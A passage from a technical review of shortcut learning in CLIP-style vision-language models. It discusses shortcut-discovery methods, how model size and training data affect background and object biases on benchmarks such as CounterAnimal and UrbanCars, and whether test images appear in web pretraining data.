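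These models combine an image encoder with a language model, so the bias could come from either part. Hosseini and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL's image encoder alone by training a simple classifier on its vectors for each HardImageNet class. The classifiers' average gap was about 8 points, similar to the full model's, and the researchers conclude that the encoder is at least partly responsible. The evidence is weak, though, because the classifiers' gaps and the full model's had a correlation of only 0.25 across the 15 classes, or 0.48 by rank, and neither value is clearly different from zero with so few classes. The test also used an older ranking of the photos instead of SpurLens's cues, and its classifiers were trained on labels, unlike zero-shot CLIP.

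### Comparing the top search results with the whole collection

The methods above need a right answer to compare with, which image search often lacks. In a search of portraits for "good person", for example, no portrait is the correct result, but a model may still rank some faces above others for no good reason.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for such preferences. They take up to 2,000 images of one kind, have a captioning model describe each image, and use a language model to pull out the objects and descriptions, such as "tie" or "smiling". After merging synonyms, they let the CLIP model rank the images for a query. For each element $e$, they subtract its share of the whole collection from its share of the top results:

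$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

An element is reported if the difference is at least 5 points and a resampling test shows it is clearly different from zero. For example, AIMv2, a model that can be used like CLIP, ranked smiling faces too high for the query "good".

The captioner may be biased too, and Parent and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this doesn't matter. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the captioner mentions a smile when there is one, and $\beta$ the probability that it mentions a smile when there is none. If the true share of smiling faces is $p$, the captions will on average show a share of $\beta + (\alpha-\beta)\,p$. Subtracting the two shares cancels the first $\beta$:

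$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

The observed difference has the right sign as long as the captioner mentions smiles more often when they are present. For example, if 40% of all faces and 60% of the top results are smiling, and the captioner mentions a smile for 60% of smiling faces ($\alpha$) and 10% of other faces ($\beta$), then captions will mention smiles for 30% of all faces and 40% of the top results. The measured difference is 10 points, while the true difference is 20.

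The proof assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in the top results as in the whole collection, which may well be false. Suppose half of women and half of men smile, both in the top results and in the whole collection, but the captioner mentions 80% of women's smiles and 40% of men's. If women make up half of the collection and 80% of the top results, smiles will appear in 30% of all captions and 36% of the top ones. The method would report a preference for smiles even though the model only prefers women. It would still report that preference if smiles were slightly rarer in the top results than in the collection.

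A small set of top results adds sampling error. Parent and colleagues give a bound for this, which guarantees the sign with probability $1-\delta$ if the expected difference exceeds

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1k+\tfrac1n\right)\ln\tfrac4\delta}$$

where $k$ is the number of top results and $n$ the size of the collection. With 2,000 images, the top 5% of results and a 5% risk of error, $\epsilon$ is about 15 points. That is three times the cut-off for reporting an element, so most of the reported associations depend on the resampling test and not on the guarantee.

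The researchers repeated the search for "person" on a second face dataset, UTKFace, to see whether the associations belong to the models or to the photos in the first dataset, FairFace. Fifteen of the associations found on FairFace involved elements that also occur in UTKFace, and 14 of these had the same sign on both datasets. The exception was smiling, which a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B ranked lower on FairFace and slightly higher on UTKFace.

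This is better than chance, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than 14 out of 15 suggests. Seven of the associations come from AIMv2, and some are closely related, such as its preferences for Asian women and Asian men. Six of the 14 differences that agreed were below 5 points on UTKFace, including one of 0.4 points. A captioner that is biased in the same way on both datasets could also produce the same false association twice.

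A smaller experiment is more convincing. Parent and colleagues turned a random half of a set of television photos gray and searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was gray, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries. When they removed the "black-and-white" direction from the query's vector, about half of the results were gray. Because they chose the gray photos at random, differences between the televisions can't explain the result.

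The test on Waterbirds shows much less. The method extracted words such as "water" and "trees" from the captions, but half of the test images have water backgrounds, so any decent captioner would mention water often. Extracting the word "water" therefore doesn't show that the method found a link between water and waterbirds.

### Collecting shortcuts from errors

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* that nobody can label every possible cue in web-scale pretraining data, so they started from a model's mistakes. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. It then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious correlation might explain and proposed the cue behind each one. Two of the researchers reviewed these errors and kept 194.

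For each of the 194 cases, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. For example, if an umbrella had led the model to call a sunny day rainy, both sets would show sunshine but only one would show umbrellas. The researchers kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the cue. The remaining 124 cases form the SpuriVerse benchmark.

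The paired pictures make this a better check than comparing ordinary photos, but the threshold is lenient. A model whose true accuracy is 70% on both sets would show a 30-point drop by luck about 11% of the time, and the chance that at least one of three such models would show it could reach about 29%. Since 64% of the cases passed, luck may explain some of them but can't explain most.

On the 124 original questions, none of the 15 models tested, the newest from early 2025, beat the 40.7% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% means little, because the researchers selected the questions from its errors. But o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were not used to select the questions, and they scored 29.0% and 27.4%. Scores below chance suggest that different models tend to choose the same wrong answers.

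Not all of the 124 cases are shortcuts in the sense used here. The categories include mistaking a mannequin for a real person, which is a confusion between things that look alike. In the largest category, with 37% of cases, the model attended to the most prominent object instead of the one in the question.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the generated pictures with misleading cues. A small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on original questions about other cues, but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. They suggest that models rely on shortcuts for part of their ordinary performance. The model may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which was wrong in every training example but is usually right elsewhere.

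### When web data make a benchmark too familiar

Research on image quality has a similar mismatch between old benchmarks and new training data. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise, compression and other damage to ImageNet photos. It was a fair test of unfamiliar images for models trained on clean ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web collections are full of blurry and compressed pictures, so a model trained on them can do well on ImageNet-C without handling any unfamiliar kind of damage.

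Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that should be rare online. One rebuilds the photo as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. To check that these are less familiar than ImageNet-C's distortions, Li and colleagues measured each benchmark's distance from LAION using a CLIP model's image vectors. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. They also cite the lower accuracy of web-trained models on LAION-C, which is weaker evidence because a common distortion can still be hard.

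Models can still classify the distorted images. Fine-tuning one model on the distortions raised its accuracy on mosaics from 45.2% to 80.6%, and the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on most of the distortions. Li and colleagues think the models probably used background pixels, among other clues, so a high score on LAION-C may depend on a shortcut.

LAION-C tests hand-picked distortions, so it doesn't discover shortcuts. But it does compare its test with the kind of data the models had learned from. None of the searches described above makes this comparison, so even a well-confirmed shortcut could come from somewhere other than the web captions.

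### What the searches miss

Most of these methods can find only cues that another model can name. On COCO, only 43% of Gemini's proposals closely matched one of GPT-4's, so switching models would have changed many of the cues tested. Hosseini and colleagues nevertheless take the overlap between the proposals of Gemini, Qwen and GPT-4 as a sign that the choice of language model hardly matters. SpurLens also drops anything that the detector can't outline, such as sunlight. It would never test for a trace of image compression, and a captioner wouldn't mention one either. Searching CLIP's components doesn't require naming a cue in advance, but a person still has to recognize what a flagged component responds to. Dreyer and colleagues also used ImageNet photos to train the components they searched, and those photos may lack some of what was in CLIP's web training data.

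Nobody seems to have measured how many shortcuts each method misses. Researchers could do this by extending the gray-television experiment. They would make several subtle changes, each to a random half of a photo collection, measure which ones affect a CLIP model's answers, and count how many of those each method finds.

A cue that correlates with errors may not cause them. The hydrants in warehouses may be smaller, older or partly hidden, and any of these could explain why Llama missed them. Editing the street out of a photo would be a better test than comparing photos with and without streets. Even the paired pictures in SpuriVerse differ in more than the cue, because the image generator creates each scene from scratch.

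The results are also weak evidence of how often a failure occurs in use. The 124 cases in SpuriVerse are 0.2% of the questions the researchers started with, but that isn't an estimate of how common shortcuts are, because at each filtering step they discarded errors they couldn't confirm. SpurLens compares accuracy at the two extremes of a ranking, and the accuracy gaps shrink when it includes more photos from the middle.

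To get from a gap to a failure rate, a user needs to know how often the cue is missing. If a share $q$ of the photos lack it, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \text{accuracy with the cue} - q \times \text{gap}$$

Llama is 13 points less accurate on hydrants when the photo shows no street. If 5% of a city's hydrant photos show no street, the shortcut lowers overall accuracy by about 0.7 points. For a company that photographs hydrants in its warehouse, it would lower accuracy by the full 13 points.

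## Do larger models or more data remove the shortcuts?

The searches above examine one model at a time. Three studies, using CounterAnimal, UrbanCars and COVAR, instead compare many models to test whether larger ones, or those trained on more image-caption pairs, rely less on shortcuts. Their results partly conflict.

### Size, quantity and filtering on CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues found that larger encoders lose less accuracy on the hard photos. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. More data of the same kind made little difference. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14. Curated data helped more. The drop was only 9.4 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B.

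The amount of data may matter more when a dataset is small. A ViT-B/16 trained on a 140-million-pair subset of DataComp dropped 21.7 points, while one trained on the full dataset dropped 16.1. The model trained on the full dataset also processed about ten times as many examples during training, so the extra pairs may not explain the whole difference.

A smaller drop in accuracy from easy to hard photos isn't always an improvement. On CounterAnimal-I, the control set whose backgrounds were selected using an ImageNet model, training the ViT-B/16 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M cut the drop from 20.5 to 16.5 points. The drop shrank because accuracy on the easy photos fell by five points, while accuracy on the hard photos fell only slightly, from 53.2% to 52.1%.

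### Does a smaller drop only reflect higher accuracy?

More accurate models tend to have smaller drops, so the comparison needs to allow for accuracy. Effective robustness, which Fang and colleagues used to compare captions with labels, is one way to do this. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) writes it for a model $m$ as

$$\mathrm{acc}_2(m) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(m))$$

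Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are accuracy on the standard and the harder test, and $\beta$ is the baseline trend.

To compare CLIP models with each other, we can replace the usual ImageNet baseline with a line fitted to the 27 CLIP models that were not used to select CounterAnimal's photos. The line predicts hard accuracy as $\beta(x) = 1.464x - 52.9$, where $x$ is easy accuracy and both are in percent. It accounts for 97% of the variation in hard accuracy. Each extra point on the easy photos goes with about 1.5 extra points on the hard ones. The last column below shows how far each model lies above or below the line.

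| Encoder | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Compared with line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | −1.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | −1.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | −0.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | −1.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | +2.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | +0.6 |
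| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | +1.7 |
| ViT-H/14, 384-pixel images | DFN-5B | 90.2% | 83.7% | 6.6 | +4.5 |

On LAION-2B, the drop was 9.4 points smaller for ViT-bigG/14 than for ViT-B/16. The line predicts 6.7 of those points from the gain in easy accuracy alone. Training ViT-B/16 on the curated DFN-2B instead of LAION-2B cut the drop by 5.6 points, nearly all of which the line predicts. For ViT-L/14, the line predicts about half of the benefit of DataComp-1B. The models typically lie about 2.5 points from the line, so most of the differences it doesn't predict are small.

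Most CLIP models with the same accuracy on the easy photos do about equally well on the hard photos, whatever their size. The shortcuts may still be weaker in larger models, which may rely less on backgrounds because they recognize the animals better. Wang and colleagues also calculated effective robustness and conclude that model size and data quality help much more than data quantity.

The choice of standard test can change which model looks more robust when the models were trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr photos. The CLIP models looked more robust than the ImageNet models when the standard test was ImageNet, but less robust when it was YFCC. Each kind of model scores relatively low on the other's data, so its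 expected accuracy on the hard test is lower and easier to exceed.

Comparisons within one data source avoid this problem. Fang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on random subsets of a dataset changed accuracy but not effective robustness. The small difference between LAION-400M and LAION-2B fits that result. Changing the kind of images has a clearer effect. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) filtered CLIP's training data in several ways. The filtering changed CLIP's effective robustness on sketches and other stylized images but hardly affected it on natural photos.

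### UrbanCars

The largest study, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), built UrbanCars, a benchmark with two shortcuts, the background and a second object. Each image shows a car pasted onto a scene, with the second object to its right. The task is to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan, or "country", such as a pickup truck. Urban scenes include alleys and crosswalks, and country scenes show forest, field and desert roads. The second object is either urban, such as a fire hydrant, traffic light or parking meter, or a farm animal.

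In the training set, the scene and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in about 90% of images, and neither does in 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of all eight combinations of car, scene and object. *Peel, Don't Whack* trained a ResNet-50 on this data. It scored 98.5% when the test groups were weighted by their share of the training set, but 20.0% on its worst group. As with Waterbirds, zero-shot CLIP is not trained on this training set.

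*Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the test set has 1,000 images, or about 125 per group. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* gives 500, which probably means 500 per class. With 125 images, a group accuracy of 60% has a sampling error of nearly nine points in either direction.

Li and colleagues warn that worst-group accuracy is a poor measure when there are several shortcuts, because it mostly reflects the groups where both the scene and the object mislead. They prefer to report separately how much accuracy falls when the scene, the object or both don't match the car.

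### Model size in the 194-model study

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos tested 194 models from the OpenCLIP collection, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The CelebA and UrbanCars scores are worst-group accuracies.

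| Correlation with | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of pretraining pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Parameters, using 80 templates | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Pretraining pairs, using 80 templates | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that model size stops predicting performance when there are several shortcuts, while the amount of data remains useful. The second half of the table weakens the claim about size, because the correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy rises to 0.19 with OpenAI's 80 templates. That correlation is weak, but with 194 models it is too large to attribute to chance.

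The main UrbanCars prompts are "a photo of a [type] car", where the urban types are "compact", "sports" and "sedan" and the country types are "truck", "jeep" and "pickup". But 43 of the 68 car models that UrbanCars labels as country are vans or non-Jeep SUVs, and none of these prompts name either type. Another of the 68, the Aston Martin V8 Vantage Convertible, is a sports car whose coupe version is labeled urban. Even a model that matches these words to images well could have trouble classifying these cars on a blank background.

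Larger models also tend to be newer and trained on better data, so Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size. They found 11 series of such models, which gave 26 pairs. On average, the larger model in a pair scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, 0.6 lower on CelebA and 4.2 lower on UrbanCars. On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 pairs, worse in 13 and the same in one.

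The loss on UrbanCars comes entirely from one family of models. The nine comparisons among SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models average a loss of 14.9 points, while the other 17 average a gain of 1.5. Accuracy also moves up and down within a series, as these examples show:

| Series | UrbanCars worst group, smallest to largest encoder |
|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0%, 78.4% |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B, 224-pixel images | 52.8%, 79.2%, 58.4% |
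| SigLIP 2, 256-pixel images | 82.4%, 34.4%, 50.4% |
| SigLIP 2, 384-pixel images | 78.4%, 38.4%, 73.6% |
| MetaCLIP 2, 224-pixel images | 46.1%, 52.0% |
| MetaCLIP 2, 378-pixel images | 76.8%, 31.2% |

Sampling error can't explain a fall from 82.4% to 34.4%. It's also unclear why larger images would reverse the ranking of the two MetaCLIP 2 models if the scores mainly reflected shortcuts. A class offset is a plausible alternative explanation. If a model is biased toward "sedan" over "truck" whatever the scene, its accuracy on some country groups could fall well below 50%. The paper doesn't report the eight group accuracies needed to confirm this or rule it out.

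Sarridis and colleagues report rank correlations between model size and performance for four parts of the test set. The correlation is 0.52 when both the scene and the object match the car, 0.49 when only the scene conflicts, 0.25 when only the object conflicts and 0.16 when both do. They suggest that larger models get better at using the context. That may be right, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how many points a model gains. All four correlations are positive, so larger models did no worse overall even when both cues were misleading.

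### Does curated data explain the differences?

Averages by dataset seem to show a large benefit from curation. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, average 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, while those trained on a Common Crawl dataset of similar size average 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point difference to curation alone.

Their own results make this doubtful. DFNDR-2B adds what they call dataset reinforcement to the filtering. Models trained on DFN-2B, which is filtered but not reinforced, average only 62.8%, about the same as LAION-2B (62.2%). MetaCLIP-400M, which is also curated, averages 47.5%. The comparison dataset may also be filtered, because OpenCLIP's Common Crawl models of this size appear to be earlier MetaCLIP models, whose makers balanced their data too.

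The effects of dataset and model design are also hard to separate. The MetaCLIP-5.4B dataset and a model family called PE have identical averages on all three benchmarks, presumably because the averages cover the same models. No statistical method could determine whether the dataset or the model design is responsible for the results.

Comparing the same encoder on two sizes of LAION gives a clearer view of data quantity:

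| Encoder | Dataset | ImageNet | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 68.0% | 77.4% | 66.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 70.2% | 81.1% | 67.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 61.6% | 81.9% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 66.1% | 80.3% | 66.0% |

On UrbanCars, the larger dataset made almost no difference to ViT-B/16, as on CounterAnimal, but raised ViT-B/32's score by 14 points. Some of the overall correlation with data size comes from models trained on very small datasets. For example, the models trained on one dataset of 13 million pairs average 3.8% on ImageNet. Among the 16 datasets with at least 400 million pairs, the models' average UrbanCars score still has a rank correlation of about 0.4 with dataset size, but with so few datasets this could be chance.

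Patch size also affects accuracy. In seven matched comparisons, moving from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 6.8 points and raised it on CelebA by an average of 1.6. The car's bounding square in UrbanCars is half as wide as the image, so at 224-pixel resolution it covers about 49 of the smaller patches but only about 12 of the larger ones, while a face in CelebA fills much more of the image.

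### COVAR and newer encoders

In COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to move objects to new backgrounds and found a modest benefit from model size. Among encoders trained on LAION-2B, accuracy on the new backgrounds rose from 59.7% for ViT-L/14 to 61.6% for ViT-bigG/14. The share of background-driven errors, as measured with heat maps, stayed at about 17%. For small objects, that share fell only from 35.5% to 32.7%.

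Agarwal and colleagues conclude that curated data reduce reliance on backgrounds. For a ViT-L/14 and small objects, the background-driven share was 30.2% with DataComp-1B and 29.6% with DFN-2B, compared with 35.5% with LAION-2B. But it was 30.1% with OpenAI's data, which they don't count as curated in this comparison. The DFN-2B model was also slightly less accurate on new backgrounds than the LAION-2B model.

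SigLIP 2 is among the most accurate model families on COVAR, but a larger share of its errors are background-driven. A SigLIP 2 model with 14-pixel patches reached 63.3% accuracy on new backgrounds, close to the 62.2% of the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B. However, 25.3% of the SigLIP 2 model's errors were background-driven, compared with 15.7% for the ViT-L/14. The share was 36.0% for a SigLIP 2 model with 32-pixel patches, though large patches also make the heat maps coarser and so less reliable.

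The difference in training loss probably isn't the reason. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) trained the same ViT-B/16 on the same DataComp data with CLIP's loss and with SigLIP's, then fitted a simple classifier to each model's image vectors from ordinary photos. Accuracy was lower on test images whose backgrounds came from a random class than on those whose backgrounds came from the same class, by 12.1 points with CLIP's loss and 11.1 with SigLIP's. A third method, which trains without mismatched pairs, was more accurate in every condition, so the training method may still matter somewhat.

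Watermarks also remain a shortcut in larger models. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet-W's watermark lowered accuracy by 4.9 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M and by 3.6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B. It raised accuracy on photos of real cartons by 12 and 16 points, respectively. ImageNet has only 50 test photos per class, so the 4-point gap between the models on cartons amounts to two photos.

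Even a tenfold increase in data may not weaken a model's social associations. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared SigLIP models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion distinct image-text pairs. The larger dataset did not reduce the models' tendency to match random ImageNet photos with the label "male" or to associate gender with occupation, though it did reduce differences in accuracy between groups of people. A study of 131 CLIP models, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), also suggests that the choice of data predicts social bias.

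### The same models in three studies

Three encoders trained on LAION-2B appear in all three studies, which makes it easier to see where the disagreement comes from.

| Encoder | CounterAnimal drop | COVAR accuracy, new background | COVAR background-driven errors, small object | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 16.0 | 59.7% | 35.5% | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 12.6 | 60.2% | 33.8% | 48.8% |
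| ViT-bigG/14 | 10.6 | 61.6% | 32.7% | 78.4% |

The largest encoder does best on every measure. The ViT-H/14 ranks between it and the smaller ViT-L/14 on CounterAnimal and COVAR, but is 24 points worse than the ViT-L/14 on UrbanCars. If the ViT-H/14 relied much more on shortcuts than the ViT-L/14, we would expect some sign of this on CounterAnimal and COVAR. Its low score more likely reflects something particular to UrbanCars, such as the class names, the pasted cars or the farm animals.

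The measures also differ. A class offset alone can't produce CounterAnimal's drop, but a change of threshold can greatly change worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, which comes from a single group of 125 images. Sarridis and colleagues also averaged over many model families, while Wang and colleagues based their conclusion about size mainly on a few encoders trained on LAION-2B or OpenAI's data.

All three studies support the narrower conclusion that larger models are usually more accurate overall, but neither size nor any dataset tested so far eliminates errors on unusual combinations of object and context. A ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B does well in all three, with the smallest drop on CounterAnimal, the highest average accuracy on COVAR and, at the lower of its two resolutions, 84.8% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group. That makes it a sensible choice among these models, but it combines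 a large encoder, small patches and a large curated dataset, so we can't tell from its results which of these matters most.

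## Were the test images in the pretraining data?

Larger web datasets are also more likely to contain the test photos themselves. If CLIP saw a test photo with its caption during training, its score could rise without CLIP getting better at classifying new photos. Such contamination is plausible for both Waterbirds and CelebA, but nobody seems to have published a count of CUB, Places or CelebA images in LAION, and outsiders can't search OpenAI's data.

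### Where the photos came from

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) notes that the birds in CUB come from Flickr. When its researchers collected new Flickr photos of the same 200 species, they had to remove copies of CUB images. Places contains scenes downloaded from image search engines. Wu and colleagues treat CelebA as a web-scraped dataset and point out that the same face photo may appear on several websites with different brightness or other edits. LAION's links come from a general archive of web pages, so the dataset could include photos from any of these sources.

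Some researchers have searched other large collections for these images:

| Test photos | Collection searched | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| CUB test set | ImageNet training set | About 5% of the test photos |
| CUB test set | Instagram photos | 10 test photos (0.17%) |
| Places validation set | Instagram photos | 151 validation photos (0.41%) |
| CUB | YFCC-100M (Flickr) | 218 Flickr photos removed |

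The first three results come from *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018). Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues trained networks on up to 3.5 billion Instagram photos. For each test photo, they found the 21 most similar Instagram photos and checked them by eye. The last result comes from *Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification* (2019). Several of the 218 Flickr photos may match the same bird photo, so we can't convert the count into a share of CUB.

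The overlap with ImageNet affects Waterbirds too. Its test set has 5,794 images, the same number as CUB's, so roughly 290 of its birds probably come from photos in ImageNet's training set. Most classifiers trained on Waterbirds start from ImageNet weights, so they may already have been trained on photos of these birds, a form of contamination that predates CLIP.

None of these counts gives a figure for LAION. Instagram users mostly post their own photos, while LAION was built from Common Crawl, which covers sites that copy pictures from each other.

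### How researchers find copies

The simplest method is to compute an exact hash, a short code such as MD5 that depends on every byte of the file. Identical files always have the same code, but saving a photo at a different size changes the code completely. Web addresses are no more reliable, since *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found copies of the same image at different addresses in LAION-2B. Captions can't identify photos either, because 54% of those in LAION-2B are duplicates.

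A perceptual hash encodes the rough pattern of light and dark in a picture, so slightly edited copies get the same or nearly the same code. *BioCAP* (2025) used this method to find copies that MD5 would miss, and counted two images as a match if their codes were within a distance of 10. It found 4.1% of one set of plant photos in its training data, but less than 0.1% of a set of bird photos from Cornell. That training data isn't LAION, but the result shows how much the rate can differ between two sets of nature photos.

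The third method counts a photo as a copy of a test image if the cosine similarity of their image vectors is above a threshold. No single threshold works for every kind of picture. At a threshold of 0.95, *FineVision* (2025) wrongly matched charts that had the same layout but different numbers, and missed true copies of hand drawings. Similarly, *Double Trouble?* (2024) found that perceptual hashes sometimes matched photos of different people's faces, and used a face recognition model to remove those matches. A search for CelebA photos would need the same step.

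The number of copies found also depends on the model. *DataComp* (2023) used a network designed to detect copied images. On a standard copy-detection test, at thresholds where 90% of each model's matches were real, this network found 80% of the copies and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 found 2%. CLIP learns to give similar vectors to pictures with similar captions, so its vectors for two different photos of mallards can be almost as close as those for two copies of one photo.

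Even a good detector can produce mostly false matches when real copies are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of images that are copies, $r$ the share of copies that the detector finds, and $f$ the share of other images that it wrongly flags. The share of its matches that are real is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose $r$ is 80% and $f$ is one in 10,000. Then 89% of the matches are real if one image in 1,000 is a copy, but fewer than 1% are real if only one in a million is a copy.

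*Aligning Forest and Trees in Images &amp; Long Captions* (2026) used DataComp's detector and threshold to compare its training data with 25,417 test images. The detector flagged 1,195 pairs, but people who inspected them confirmed only 15 test images as real overlaps.

DataComp's detector flagged about 2.8% of 16.8 billion downloaded images, or roughly 470 million, as near-duplicates of test images. DataComp has about 700,000 test images, so that would be an average of almost 700 copies of each one, and many of the matches are probably false. False matches do little harm when filtering training data, because losing a few hundred million images hardly matters in such a large pool, but they would make the 2.8% figure useless as a measure of contamination. DataComp's 38 evaluation tasks also don't include Waterbirds or CelebA, so the filter didn't target their source photos.

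### Counts for other test sets

Two groups have searched LAION-400M for images from the same six ImageNet test sets. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), which trained many of the OpenCLIP models, looked for images with identical perceptual hashes. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for images whose CLIP vectors were less than 0.05 apart.

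| Test set | Perceptual hash | CLIP vectors |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.02% | 0.14% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photos) | 1.35% | 0.24% |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 3.80% | 0.99% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 5.15% | 3.05% |
| ImageNet-A (photos chosen to be hard) | 0.40% | 0.07% |
| ObjectNet | 0.10% | 0% |

The hash finds more matches than the CLIP vectors in every test set, up to about seven times as many. Some of these are false, because this kind of hash easily confuses pictures with plain backgrounds. The strict threshold for CLIP vectors probably misses some real copies. Both methods find the highest share of matches in the two sets of artworks and sketches and the lowest in ObjectNet, whose photos were taken specially for the test, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

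The estimate of 700 million duplicate images mentioned earlier comes from *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Simon and colleagues, 2023). The duplicates make up about a third of LAION-2B, which is only part of LAION-5B. The estimate doesn't measure how many test images are in the training data, but a model would train more often on a test photo that appears on many websites than on one that appears once.

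### Do copies raise the score?

In the original CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues searched OpenAI's private pretraining data for images from 35 test sets, choosing the match threshold for each set by eye. They found no copies from nine of the sets, and the median overlap was 2.2%. CUB was not among the 35, but Birdsnap, another collection of bird photos, was. Its overlap of 12.1% was the second highest.

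They then compared accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on the part without copies. If a share $d$ of the images are copies, the difference is

$$A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{clean}}=d\,(A_{\text{copies}}-A_{\text{clean}})$$

Dividing the difference by $d$ therefore shows how much better the model did on the copies. The table gives the result for the two test sets with the most overlap in the CLIP paper, and for two that *Reproducible scaling laws* tested with a ViT-H/14.

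| Test set | Share of copies | Effect on overall accuracy | Advantage on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap | 12.1% | +0.6 points | About 5 points |
| Country211 (where a photo was taken) | 21.5% | +0.2 points | About 1 point |
| ImageNet-R | 3.80% | +0.11 points | About 3 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 5.15% | −0.02 points | None |

Pretraining on a test photo seems to help CLIP only slightly, perhaps because the photo's caption often doesn't contain the correct label. Flickr captions of bird photos may well name the species, which could explain why Birdsnap shows the largest advantage.

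The last two rows are less reliable because false matches dilute the advantage and because *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* looked for copies in LAION-400M, although its ViT-H/14 was trained on LAION-2B. The smaller dataset isn't part of the larger one, and the supposedly clean images may include some that the model was trained on.

### Retraining without similar images

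A model may also benefit from training images that are merely similar to the test images. Researchers who sort matches by hand usually distinguish these from duplicates. For example, *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) assigned each suspected pair to one of four categories and found near-duplicates in the training set for 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the effect of similarity by retraining CLIP. They removed near-duplicates from LAION-400M, leaving about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the closest match in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that match was. This left the test images no more similar to the web data than to ImageNet. They trained a ViT-B/32 from scratch on each version of the data.

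| Images deleted | Number | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Close to ImageNet's test photos | 0.4 million | 68.6% | 49.6% | 72.7% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Close to any of the six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

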